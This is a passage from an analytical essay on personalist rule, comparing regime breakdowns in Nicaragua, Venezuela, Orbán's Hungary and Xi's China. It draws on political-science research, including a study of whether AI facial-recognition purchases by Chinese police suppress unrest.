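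The Arab uprisings of 2011 offer a small test on cases outside the data. Geddes and colleagues classed Tunisia and Egypt as party regimes, and Libya and Yemen as personalist. Based only on regime type and the record since 1990, they gave the first two a 67 percent chance of democracy and the other two a 50 percent chance. Those odds imply two or three democracies out of four. But they warned that violence would lower the chances, and if the rate for forced collapses applied to all four countries, there would be at most one. Tunisia became a democracy and remained one until its president suspended parliament in 2021. Egypt had an elected president for a year before the army removed him, and Libya and Yemen fell into civil war. How the regimes ended predicted these outcomes better than regime type did, though four countries in the same region and year are hardly independent cases.

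Nicaragua's own history fits this pattern. After a war removed Somoza in 1979, the Sandinistas set up a new autocracy. They lost an election in 1990, and democracy followed. The country was poor both times, but the two regimes also differed, since Somoza's depended on a family and the Sandinistas' on a party. By 1990 the Soviet Union was also no longer willing to support distant allies, and Nicaraguans could expect American aid and an end to the Contra war if Chamorro won.

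The weak institutions Somoza left behind help explain the Sandinistas' hold on power after 1979 much better than they explain Ortega's return. When Somoza's National Guard dissolved, Nicaragua had no army or police except the guerrillas, so the Sandinistas could build both to suit themselves. By 2007, when Ortega returned to the presidency, the country had a professional army, several parties and a free press. He took over its courts and electoral council from within.

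The similarity between Somoza's pact of 1950 and Ortega's of 2000 is part of the evidence that lasting conditions in Nicaragua favored strongmen. In both pacts, a strongman and his main opponent divided public posts between them and left everyone else with less influence. Many Nicaraguan politicians seem to have seen the state as something for party leaders to share out. But Nicaragua also held several competitive elections between the two pacts, so these conditions made a new dictatorship easier to establish without making it certain.

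International conditions also affect whether another dictatorship follows. Personalist regimes that fell between 1990 and 2010 became democracies about half the time, much more often than earlier ones. The end of the Cold War is a more likely explanation than a sudden improvement in the institutions strongmen left behind. Afterward, the United States had less reason to support friendly dictators, and the Soviet Union no longer existed to support hostile ones.

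Frantz and Kendall-Taylor found that personalist dictators who create their own party are more likely to democratize than those who rule without one or ally with an existing party. These parties rarely constrain the leader. Since the Second World War, only two personalist regimes, in Georgia and Guinea-Bissau, have had a party whose top posts the leader did not control. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor argue that creating a party makes democratization more likely because it encourages peaceful mass protest and changes the connections among the elite. Ortega took over a party that already existed, so their finding gives little reason to expect democracy to follow him.

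### Whether revolutions produce parties or strongmen

Some revolutions have produced the most durable party regimes in the world. *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022), by the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, attributes this durability to the conflict that radical revolutions provoke. Revolutionaries who attack powerful interests at home and abroad usually have to fight a war soon afterwards. If they survive, they have a united leadership and a loyal army, and they have destroyed the landowners, churches and old officers who might have organized against them.

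But a revolution that destroys every rival organization also leaves nothing outside the ruling party that could stop its leader. He can then become a dictator over his own colleagues if they are no longer able to resist him. Anne Meng and Jack Paine found in 2022 that rebel movements that won power in Africa tended to stay in power because their leaders shared it with fellow commanders, for instance by giving one of them the defence ministry. The leaders could hardly refuse, since those commanders had their own troops.

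The Sandinistas began in much the same way. In 1979 each faction had its own fighters and its own three seats in the leadership. The Contra war gave them a reason to stay united, as Levitsky and Way would expect, but it also exhausted the country, and they lost power after less than eleven years. After 1990 the commanders lost their ministries, and only Daniel Ortega's brother Humberto still had troops, until he left the army in 1995. Daniel controlled the party's organization and nominations. When he returned to the presidency in 2007, none of the other commanders could make him share power.

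Revolutions have therefore led to both outcomes, sometimes in the same country. Mexico's revolutionary generals agreed to rotate the presidency while they still had armies, whereas Stalin became a dictator inside a party that had won a civil war. Yoweri Museveni won power in Uganda as a rebel in 1986, when he complained about African leaders who "want to overstay in power". He later had his term limits removed and is still president at 81.

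### Venezuela after Maduro

US forces captured Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela on January 3, 2026, but left most of his government in place. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. CBS News reported in *Most of Nicolás Maduro's top aides remain in Venezuela* that most of the people closest to him were still in the country, including some the United States wanted to arrest.

Rodríguez has since removed some of them. By June she had dismissed Maduro's aide-de-camp and a daughter of Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor. Semana's *Delcy Rodríguez sigue con la limpieza en Venezuela* (2026) also lists Vladimir Padrino, the long-serving defence minister, among those who had gone. But in September La Verdad's *Misión ONU* (2026) named him among the officials still in power, so he may only have changed jobs. It also reported that UN investigators had linked at least 12 political officials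 in her government to human rights violations and crimes against humanity.

Another of those officials is Diosdado Cabello, one of the most powerful men in Maduro's government. The United States had accused him of drug trafficking and offered $25 million for his capture. By July he was working closely with Washington, according to El País' *La transformación de Diosdado Cabello* (2026).

Rodríguez came from Maduro's inner circle, so by the rules Geddes and colleagues use, Maduro's regime has so far outlasted him. It had already survived one change of leader, when Chávez died in 2013, and it had a large party and an army whose generals had much to lose if it fell.

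Venezuela is a weak test of what happens when a strongman falls, because the United States removed Maduro and then chose to work with his colleagues. Without that support, they might have fought one another or lost to the opposition. The dismissals may also start a new round of personalization, if Rodríguez is replacing Maduro's loyalists with her own.

At the end of October, Rodríguez promised elections under a "renewed" electoral authority but set no date, and said she was "the right person" to lead the process (MercoPress, *I am the right person*, 2026). In an interview the next month, she said she had never wanted to take part in elections. Asked whether she would run, she answered "I don't know" (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026).

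## Orbán's Hungary: an elected strongman who lost an election

Viktor Orbán of Hungary weakened the checks on his power almost entirely by legal means, and in April 2026 he lost an election under rules his own party had written. He was prime minister from 1998 to 2002 and again from 2010 to 2026. Like Ortega, he filled the courts and the election authority with loyalists, but he did not jail the rivals who might have beaten him.

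### Rewriting the rules

In 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53 percent of the vote and 68 percent of the seats in parliament. Hungary's election law of 1989 gave the largest party a big bonus in seats, and a two-thirds majority in the single chamber could amend the constitution. A Socialist-led coalition had held 72 percent of the seats after 1994, but it reassured its opponents by adding a clause that required four-fifths of parliament to approve a new constitution. Fidesz used its majority to delete that clause. Scheppele (2022), in *How Viktor Orbán Wins*, counts twelve constitutional amendments in Orbán's first year. Parliament then debated a new constitution for nine days and passed it on a party-line vote.

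New electoral laws cut parliament to 199 seats, with 106 for single-member constituencies and 93 for party lists. The smallest constituencies had about 60,000 voters, while the largest, mostly in areas that favoured the left, had about 90,000. Scheppele cites a calculation that Fidesz would finish ten seats ahead of the left if the two tied in votes. The laws also abolished the second round of voting, so a candidate could win a constituency with far less than half the vote. In 2014 the opposition split, and Fidesz won 91 percent of the constituencies with 45 percent of the vote.

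Many mixed electoral systems compensate parties for the votes of their losing candidates. In a less visible change, Hungary began to compensate parties for their winning candidates' surplus votes too. If candidate X beats candidate Y by 400 votes to 200, Y's party adds 200 votes to its national list. X needed only 201 votes to win, so X's party adds the other 199 to its own list. This rule gave Fidesz five or six extra seats at each of the next three elections, and without them it would have fallen short of a two-thirds majority every time.

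Fidesz kept changing the rules as its opponents adapted. From 2020, a party needed candidates in 71 constituencies, up from 27, to run a national list. This made it harder for opposition parties to divide constituencies among themselves, so six of them merged into one list for the 2022 election. A 2021 law then let people register to vote in districts where they did not live, which allowed Fidesz to move supporters into close races. Orbán won by 20 points. Scheppele concluded that he could stay in power "indefinitely" as long as he controlled the election rules.

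The two-thirds majority also let Fidesz fill the Constitutional Court, the prosecution service, the State Audit Office and the media regulator. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe's assembly, points out that two-thirds rules should normally encourage consensus. When one party holds two-thirds of the seats, the same rules let it choose alone, and they later stop a government with an ordinary majority from undoing its choices. The seven elected members of the National Election Commission, for example, have nine-year terms that run until September 2031.

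### Friendly owners and friendly contractors

In 2010 Orbán's government withdrew state advertising from critical news outlets and pressured private advertisers to do the same. Many outlets began to fail, Orbán's friends bought them cheaply, and the state advertising then returned. One of these owners, Lajos Simicska, turned against Orbán and used his outlets to campaign against him before the 2018 election, but eventually handed his companies to Orbán loyalists. After that election, friendly owners donated more than 500 outlets to a single foundation, which made another such defection much less likely.

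In 2022 the opposition's candidate for prime minister received five minutes on public television to present his programme. During the 2026 campaign, according to Hispán, the government and Fidesz together received about 65 percent of the airtime on the main public channel's news. The largest opposition party, Tisza, received about 29 percent, and most of that coverage was negative.

Public contracts made Orbán's allies rich, as seized plantations had done for Mobutu's. According to the news site Hvylya, a Financial Times analysis of almost 350,000 contracts found that companies belonging to 13 of Orbán's associates won 14 percent of all the money awarded under his rule, compared with 1 percent in the five years before. Their yearly income from contracts rose from €121 million to €1.8 billion.

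Those figures somewhat overstate the change, because people usually identify a ruler's favoured businessmen after they have become rich, and any group chosen that way would show a steep rise. Figures on competition are harder to dismiss. *Corruption Risk in Hungarian Public Procurement* (2026), by CRCB, a Budapest research centre openly hostile to Orbán, reports that in 2025, 71 percent of the contracts won by firms linked to 13 leading allies had only one bidder, compared with 29 percent for other Hungarian firms. Before 2010 the two groups had much the same rate. A single bid doesn't prove corruption, since some work is so specialized that only one firm can do it, but specialization would not explain why the gap appeared only after Orbán took power.

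Some of the money paid for propaganda. The government's communication office awarded contracts worth €683 million in 2024. CRCB calculates that two firms linked to one businessman won 140 of those contracts for each one they lost.

### Why nobody in Fidesz stopped him

Orbán needed two-thirds of parliament to vote for each of these constitutional changes, and for years Fidesz's members did. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright argue in *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* that the ruling party explains the collapse of democracies better than voters' enthusiasm for strongmen does. A personalist party exists mainly to further its leader's career.

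Senior figures in an established party usually have their own supporters and have worked together for years. They can unite against a leader who goes too far, and they can expect their careers to continue after he falls. In a personalist party, many of the top people are relatives, friends or newcomers who owe their positions to the leader. They have little practice acting together and would probably lose office with him. The leader may also be less attached to democratic rules, because he did not spend years negotiating and compromising inside a party. In the podcast interview *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat* (Democracy Paradox, 2026), Frantz contrasts such parties with Britain's Conservatives, who punished their own prime minister, Boris Johnson.

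*Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) tests the theory with an index of every democratic leader from 1991 to 2020. The index combines ten items in a model much like the one behind the yearly index for dictators. Eight items describe the leader's career before he took office, including whether he created his party, how long he had belonged to it, and which party and government posts he had held. The other two are expert ratings of how far the party serves one person's will and how far the government presents its leader as extraordinary. Party creation and length of membership contribute the most information.

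The index uses leaders' earlier careers so that it does not measure the behaviour it is supposed to predict. An expert who has watched a leader attack the courts may call him a populist for that reason, and populism would then seem to predict attacks on courts. A leader's later behaviour can't change whether he founded his party.

| | Leader created the party | Party chose the leader |
|---|---|---|
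| Average level of democracy (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Share of years with a steep decline | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| Share of years in which democracy collapsed | 3.1% | 0.9% |

A steep decline is a fall in democracy of at least 10 percent from the level the leader inherited. The raw gaps arise partly because weak democracies are more likely to elect founders of new parties. Frantz and colleagues therefore also compared leaders within the same country, allowing for the age of the democracy, its level when the leader arrived and the strength of its party system. In these comparisons, a one-standard-deviation rise in personalism increased the yearly chance of a steep decline by about 1.5 percentage points. In similar tests, it increased the chance of collapse by about one percentage point.

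Only 27 leaders presided over steep declines, so coding a few leaders differently could noticeably change these estimates. Most party founders do no such damage. Democracy collapsed under 12.5 percent of them, compared with 3.9 percent of other leaders.

Orbán is hard to score on the index. He helped found Fidesz in 1988, which suggests a high score, but by 2010 he had belonged to it for 22 years, which suggests a low one. He gained much of his control of the party between his two periods in office. According to CNAS's *Democracy under Threat* (2023), he changed the party's constitution so that he could select its local leaders, all its parliamentary candidates and the head of its parliamentary group. Eight of the index's ten items record only posts and party history, so they would largely miss this change. The change still supports the theory's main point, because by 2010 a Fidesz politician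 who opposed Orbán could expect to lose their seat at the next election.

### Why voters put up with it

Orbán also needed millions of voters. Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, explain why people who value democracy may still vote for a politician who undermines it. In their model a voter dislikes undemocratic behaviour but also wants a candidate close to her own policy views. Let δ be how much she cares about democracy, α how much she cares about policy, and D the distance between the two candidates' policies. If the candidate on the right behaves undemocratically, the point that separates his voters from his opponent's moves to the right by

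δ / (2αD).

As an invented example, suppose policy runs from 0 to 10, voters are spread evenly along it, δ is 4 and α is 1. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, the dividing point moves from 5 to 6, and the undemocratic candidate loses 10 percent of the electorate. If they stand at 2 and 8, it moves only to 5.33, and he loses about 3 percent. Voters care about democracy equally in both cases, but in the second they would have to accept much worse policies to defend it.

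Graham and Svolik tested this by asking a representative sample of Americans to choose between invented candidates with randomly assigned parties, policies and positions on democracy. Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7 percent of their vote on average, but only 3.5 percent when the pairings resembled real elections. About 13 percent of respondents were willing to punish an undemocratic candidate when that meant voting for the other party. Voters who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished undemocratic behaviour at four times the rate of those who strongly preferred one of them.

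A real election gave a similar result. In 2017, a candidate for the US House of Representatives in Montana assaulted a journalist the day before the election, after many people had already voted by post. Graham and Svolik compared postal votes with election-day votes and found that voters turned against him only in politically moderate precincts.

Svolik and others repeated the experiment in Hungary in the summer of 2023 with 1,014 people. *Identity, Partisanship, Polarization* reports that a candidate who took an undemocratic position lost 4.8 percent of the vote, less than in any of the seven other European countries already studied. Belonging to the respondent's favourite party added about 36 points, so an undemocratic candidate from that party still came out 31 points ahead. Fidesz supporters punished undemocratic positions least.

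In the podcast, Frantz argues instead that busy people judge what is normal in a democracy by watching their own party's leaders, so they may not realize anything is wrong when all of those leaders approve. But most of Graham and Svolik's respondents could tell undemocratic practices from democratic ones, which suggests that they knowingly put their party first. Frantz's explanation may apply more in Hungary, where people did worse on a similar test than those in the other European countries. The two effects also reinforce each other, because a party whose senior figures never object gives its voters no respectable reason to switch.

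Some support for Orbán came from pressure rather than tolerance. By 2016 a public works programme employed about 223,000 people in jobs that local mayors could give or withhold. Scheppele cites research that found officials had threatened to fire some of the programme's workers in 2014 if they did not vote for Fidesz.

### The defeat of April 2026

Tisza, led by Péter Magyar, won 53.2 percent of the vote and 141 seats on April 12, 2026. Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic partner won 38.6 percent and 52 seats, according to the final results in Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026). Orbán congratulated Magyar on election night. KSH's *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary* (2026) puts turnout at 79.6 percent, up from 70.2 percent in 2022. Fidesz's vote fell from about 3 million to 2.4 million, so new voters alone can't explain the result.

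| Election | Winner | Share of the vote | Share of the seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% |

Some of Orbán's electoral rules, such as the constituency boundaries, favoured Fidesz, while others, such as winner compensation, favoured whichever party came first. The boundaries would have mattered in a close race, but Tisza led by almost 15 points. The rules that had given Orbán his two-thirds majorities then helped give Tisza one.

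Hispán's explanation begins with the economy. Stagnation, exceptionally high inflation and worsening public services had undermined Fidesz's claim to provide stability. In 2022 Orbán had softened inflation by freezing fuel and food prices and had paid pensioners an extra month's pension, at great cost to the budget. Soon afterwards the European Union suspended part of Hungary's funding over the rule of law. Scheppele had suggested that a shortage of money might be the one threat Orbán could not prevent, and that suggestion has held up much better than the word "indefinitely" in her essay.

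Magyar was also much more acceptable to conservatives than the opposition of 2022, a coalition that included the left and that most conservatives had refused to vote for. He came from Fidesz circles, and his former wife had been Orbán's justice minister. He broke with the party in early 2024, during a scandal over a presidential pardon for a man who had helped cover up child sexual abuse. ECPS's *Explaining Hungary’s Paradox* stresses that he knew the system's language, networks and weaknesses from the inside. In Graham and Svolik's terms, Magyar reduced D, so a Fidesz voter who disliked corruption no longer had to accept left-wing policies to punish it.

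Tisza campaigned in person across the country, which helped it reach people who saw little of it on television. Most other opposition parties stood aside, and only five parties ran national lists, the fewest since 1990. The opposition had also united in 2022 and lost, so unity alone can't have been enough. The economy and the challenger had both changed since then, and it's impossible to tell from one election which change mattered more.

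Fidesz's side also made heavy use of artificial intelligence. The international election observers' *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (ODIHR, 2026) reports that politicians circulated AI-generated videos to discredit their opponents and spread fear of an opposition victory. Anonymous TikTok accounts posted fabricated news reports. Yet monitors who tracked almost 900 political accounts found that Fidesz politicians posted far more than Tisza's candidates and got fewer reactions. The videos did not keep Orbán in power, although they may have kept some of his voters loyal. People could also compare claims about war and foreign plots with the prices and hospitals they knew at first hand.

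Fidesz did not try to overturn the result. Observers rated the voting positively in 99 percent of the polling stations they visited, and a 15-point defeat would have been hard to hide. Orbán also had less to fear from losing than most of the rulers described above. He had not killed his opponents, his party still had 52 seats, and many of his appointees had years left in office. Ortega accepted defeat in 1990 under somewhat similar conditions.

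### Magyar and the appointees

On election night Magyar called on President Tamás Sulyok, the chief prosecutor, senior judges and the heads of the audit office and media authority to resign, according to Kun.uz's *Hungary’s Tisza Party wins parliamentary majority in election setback for Orbán*. With 141 seats, he had the votes to change the rules that protected these officials.

The argument for removing such officials is that Fidesz alone chose them, for its own benefit, and that if they stay, they can block laws and investigations that a clear majority of voters asked for. The argument against it is that Orbán also won a two-thirds majority in 2010, claimed a mandate for sweeping change, and used it to replace officials before their terms ended. If each new supermajority does this, fixed terms protect nobody, and the next government can dismiss Magyar's appointees just as easily.

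*How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) judges the Magyar government's first four months favourably, despite some stumbles. The government closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had used to intimidate civic groups, and created an agency to recover stolen public assets. It also decided to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which can investigate corruption involving EU money. This places a check on Magyar's own government too, since he does not appoint the office's leaders. Carothers also notes that Tisza governs without a coalition partner and that Magyar dominates parliament.

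Magyar also shows warning signs that Frantz and her co-authors describe. He leads a new party built around him, and few of its members had political careers before they joined. Judging by their figures, most such leaders do not destroy democracy, but few of them began, as Magyar did, with enough seats to rewrite the constitution.

Other countries' records are also discouraging. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026) cites a study which found that nearly 70 percent of 102 attempts to reverse a slide into autocracy between 1900 and 2023 led to democracy. But a second study found that over the last thirty years, 90 percent of the democracies that recovered this way began to slide again within five years. A new slide need not end in dictatorship, and Poland and Brazil, two of Scheppele's closest comparisons, still hold competitive elections.

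### Whether Hungary was ever a dictatorship

The European Parliament called Hungary a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy". Freedom House still rated the country Partly Free, so Scheppele overstated the agreement when she wrote in 2022 that every organization that rates democracies had classed it as an autocracy. Frantz and her co-authors treated Hungary as a democracy in their data up to 2020, but by 2023 CNAS, where Kendall-Taylor works, was describing Orbán as "pushing Hungary into authoritarianism".

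Whether Orbán's Hungary was an autocracy depends on the test. Geddes and her colleagues count an autocracy as beginning when an elected government rigs the rules against its competitors, and Orbán's changes could qualify. Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland instead give great weight to whether a ruling party ever loses an election and leaves office. By that standard, his defeat is evidence that Hungary had been a democracy all along, though it is odd that nobody can classify a government under this rule until it has lost.

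Hungary was probably a mild electoral autocracy in Orbán's later years in power. He controlled policy and appointments about as firmly as many dictators do. But opposition parties governed Budapest, and he did not use the army or police to stay in power, though most of the rulers in the earlier cases would have.

Orbán's defeat does little to undermine the theory of personalist parties, which predicts that such parties will let a leader dismantle checks on his power, as Fidesz did, but not that he will win every election. Frantz points out that Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil and Macky Sall of Senegal also led weak parties, and voters rejected both. Magyar's career fits the theory too, since he had to leave Fidesz's circles before he could oppose Orbán effectively. But the result is evidence against playing down the role of voters. About 600,000 of Orbán's former voters helped to remove him after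 Fidesz's politicians had failed to stop him for sixteen years. The 2023 Hungarian experiment had found extremely strong party loyalty, but it could not show how many people would still feel that loyalty three years later.

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey, who helped found his ruling party in 2001, went further than Orbán. After he survived a coup attempt in July 2016, his government dismissed or suspended more than 100,000 public employees. A referendum the next year gave him an executive presidency. In March 2019 his party narrowly lost the election for mayor of Istanbul. The national election council annulled the result and ordered a new vote for June, which his party lost by a much wider margin. In March 2025 a court jailed the city's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, on corruption charges that he denied. The same day, İmamoğlu's party held a primary to make him its presidential candidate.

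## Xi's China: personal rule with AI surveillance

Unlike Orbán, Xi Jinping never had to win an election, but he took over a party whose leaders had spent thirty years trying to prevent personal rule. ChinaFile describes him as China's most dominant ruler since Mao Zedong died in 1976. His government also uses facial recognition and other AI to watch the public on a scale that earlier dictators could not have afforded.

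### A party designed to prevent another Mao

Mao ruined or killed many of his colleagues in his last decade, and the survivors wanted to stop any later leader from doing the same. As *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) describes, Deng Xiaoping and his allies introduced fixed terms, term limits and a retirement age, gave more authority to government agencies, and held party meetings regularly. Jiang Zemin handed the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it to Xi in November 2012.

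These rules had gaps. The constitution limited the president to two terms, but the presidency is largely ceremonial, and only custom limited how long the party leader could serve. Deng himself had dominated China without holding the top party or state post.

Few of Xi's colleagues could enforce the rules anyway. In The Diplomat's *China's Political Coalitions of the Weak* (2022), the political scientist Victor Shih explains that for years weak technocrats had promoted other weak technocrats, who had no close ties to the army. Xi had such ties because his father was a revolutionary leader. His best-known rival from a similar family, Bo Xilai, had lost his posts over a murder scandal a few months before Xi took power.

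Xi began with a campaign against corruption. It reached Zhou Yongkang, who had run the police and courts and sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. Until then, the committee's members had been safe from prosecution. The campaign also brought down two former vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. By the party's own count, investigators punished about 1.5 million people in five years. Xi also set up and chaired new committees on economic reform, national security and the internet, which took much of economic policy away from the prime minister.

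In March 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential term limit by a vote of 2,958 to 2. Anyone could recognize this as a power grab, as Mexicans would have if a president had stayed on after his term, but by then nobody was strong enough to stop it. Xi took a third term as party leader in October 2022 and filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies.

### The purge of the generals

In 2023 Xi began purging commanders he had promoted himself. According to CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026), a collection of essays from a Washington research centre, 101 senior officers had lost their posts or disappeared from public view since 2022. The purge had affected roughly 52 percent of the army's about 176 positions at that level.

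The most important victim was Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. His father had fought alongside Xi's, and Xi had kept him on past the usual retirement age. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Both lost their seats on the state's military commission in August, leaving Xi and one other active member (AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that the Politburo approved their expulsion from the party and the army in September.

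The party expelled 33 more people on October 29, and still only two of the Central Military Commission's seven seats were filled (Mann, 2026, *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*). Xi holds one, and Zhang Shengmin, the general who led the purges, holds the other. Zhang joined the Politburo in November (Wright, 2026, *China’s Military Purges Accelerate*). Xi has appointed new generals to some key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seem to hold many others (CNA, 2026, *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild*).

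Researchers disagree about why Xi is purging his generals. Wuthnow studied the officers' careers in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals* (2026) and concluded that most of the dismissals look like an effort to clean up corrupt parts of the army before 2027, when Xi wants it ready for combat. Thomas Christensen, writing for CSIS, calls the corruption charge "a red herring" because nobody could reach the top of that army without giving, taking or tolerating bribes. State media accused two expelled generals of corruption and also of being "disloyal and dishonest to the Party", according to AP's *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026).

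The two explanations are compatible. If almost every general has broken the law, the leader can choose whom to prosecute, and those he spares know he could prosecute them next. So even a sincere campaign against corruption would increase Xi's personal power.

The army went through a similar purge after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. John Culver, also writing for CSIS, recalls that the party replaced six of seven regional commanders and cut the military commission from ten members to four. That purge came out of a struggle between factions and ended with Deng removing the two brothers who had led it, but nobody now appears able to remove Xi.

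### Weak colleagues

Shih's book *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) gives one reason an ageing leader might get rid of able and well-connected men. In the interview *Victor Shih on 'coalitions of the weak' and how China is ruled*, Marquis asked Shih what he meant by "weak", and Shih began by defining a strong official as someone with long experience and a large network of followers. The veterans who won China's civil war with Mao fitted this description and considered themselves his equals. When Mao's policies caused a famine that killed tens of millions, some of them criticized him openly.

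Mao gradually replaced them with people who could not challenge him. Some were junior propaganda writers, whom he could easily replace. Others were generals from the Fourth Front Army, which had split from the main Communist force in the 1930s. Their files labelled them "counter-revolutionary splittists", so Mao could destroy any of them by bringing up the past.

Egorov and Sonin's model explains why a ruler might want a less able adviser, but Shih adds that he can rely on one only if his state is well organized. If an army reliably obeys orders, even a weak man can order a division to move. In a disorganized state, the ruler needs lieutenants with their own followings. Discussing *Coalitions of the Weak* with UC San Diego, Shih said that relying on weak officials damages the state over time, because they don't dare build up their ministries or pursue their own policies.

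After the 2022 congress, Shih thought it was too early to say that Xi was following Mao. Most of the new leaders were well-connected men who had worked with Xi in the provinces. Shih expected a coalition of the weak to appear, if at all, at the next congress, due in 2027, or the one after. The events of 2026 fit his theory better than those of 2022. Zhang Youxia was a combat veteran with a large following, while Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline and personnel work. But a man who investigates other generals may gain a lot of power, as Stalin's police chiefs did.

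### Whether the party still constrains Xi

Several scholars have warned against treating Xi as an ordinary strongman. Good Authority's *Did Xi Jinping Just Become China's Strongman* notes that he works within a well-organized party, that his officials rose through its ranks, and that competence still counts in promotions. Xi did not create the party, and leaders usually meet more resistance from parties they inherited than from parties they founded. The Diplomat's *The Ideological Shift Behind Xi's Clean Sweep* (2022) argues that Xi would not have bothered to fill the party's committees with allies if those committees no longer mattered. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *How Powerful Is Xi Jinping*, the political scientist Yuhua Wang says that formal posts are a poor measure of power in China, since Deng held fewer of them than Xi.

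These arguments show that Xi needs the party to govern, but not that it could remove him. Stalin also needed officials to run factories and collect grain. Recent evidence on whether the party could remove Xi points towards personal rule. Saunders argues in *PLA Watch #17* that Xi long respected many of the army's institutional interests, but that the latest purges cast doubt on whether he still does.

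The Central Committee, which could in principle replace Xi, met in October 2026 with 162 full members present, according to Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026). The 2022 party congress had elected 205. Some of the missing members may have died or been ill, but others had lost their seats in the purges. Those present endorsed "Xi Jinping Thought on Party Building".

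The party may matter most when Xi, who is 73, dies or becomes too ill to rule. He has named no successor, and Meng's research suggests this makes a peaceful handover less likely. But the party governed China before Xi and could keep governing after him, as the Soviet party did after Stalin.

### What the police bought after protests

The best evidence on whether AI helps a dictatorship control the public comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three kinds of data on facial recognition:

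- 9,267 episodes of political unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports
- almost three million government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019, of which about 28,000 were public-security contracts with firms that make facial-recognition AI
- the software that 7,837 of these firms registered with the government, and 176 export deals

One contract, with a city police department in the north-east, called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

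The study first tested whether local governments bought AI because of unrest. It followed 344 prefectures (large administrative districts) every quarter, controlling for permanent differences between them and for events that affected all of China. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest began.

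Something else, such as a local recession, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The researchers therefore used weather, which the police don't control. When people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Using only the unrest predicted by weather, the researchers estimated a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits had desk jobs.

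It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect in places that already had more AI. In simplified form, their model is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather) + prefecture effect + quarter effect.

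The estimates were b = 0.92 and c = −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock of AI was one standard deviation above average, the increase was a quarter smaller (0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69). Where police had bought both AI and cameras, it was smaller by more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks.

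The result is good but not overwhelming evidence that facial recognition suppresses unrest. In the basic model, the estimate of c is just under twice its standard error, though the result is somewhat stronger when the model allows for local population. Unlike the weather, AI purchases were not random, so prefectures with more AI may also have had better police. Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. The researchers say that China's stability does not (yet) depend mainly on AI.

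The firms that supplied the police benefited as well. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent. About half of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, and the study found no sign that firms without contracts suffered.

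One likely reason is that police contracts give firms access to huge amounts of government data, which they can use to train other products. Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts had a larger effect than non-police contracts won by other firms in the same places. But in one version of the comparison, which adjusted for firm and contract size, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes an opposing effect, in which censorship and surveillance discourage creative research.

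### Language models and exports

All these data predate current AI. The systems Chinese police bought before 2020 could match faces, but they could not read a complaint and judge whether it was political.

Newer systems can detect indirect criticism. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked set of 133,000 texts that someone in China had assembled for a language model that flags sensitive posts. The texts included complaints about police who extort money from business owners, and a story that used the saying "when the tree falls, the monkeys scatter". A keyword filter would probably miss such an indirect remark about a ruler's fall. *The party's AI* (2025), by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that AI now does much of the online censorship in China, though companies still need human reviewers for political judgement.

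In October 2025 OpenAI reported that a user with apparent links to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a warning system that would track the movements of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, by comparing travel bookings with police records. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had built it. Such leaks and proposals show what officials want, but they are much weaker evidence than *AI-tocracy* about whether the tools reduce protest.

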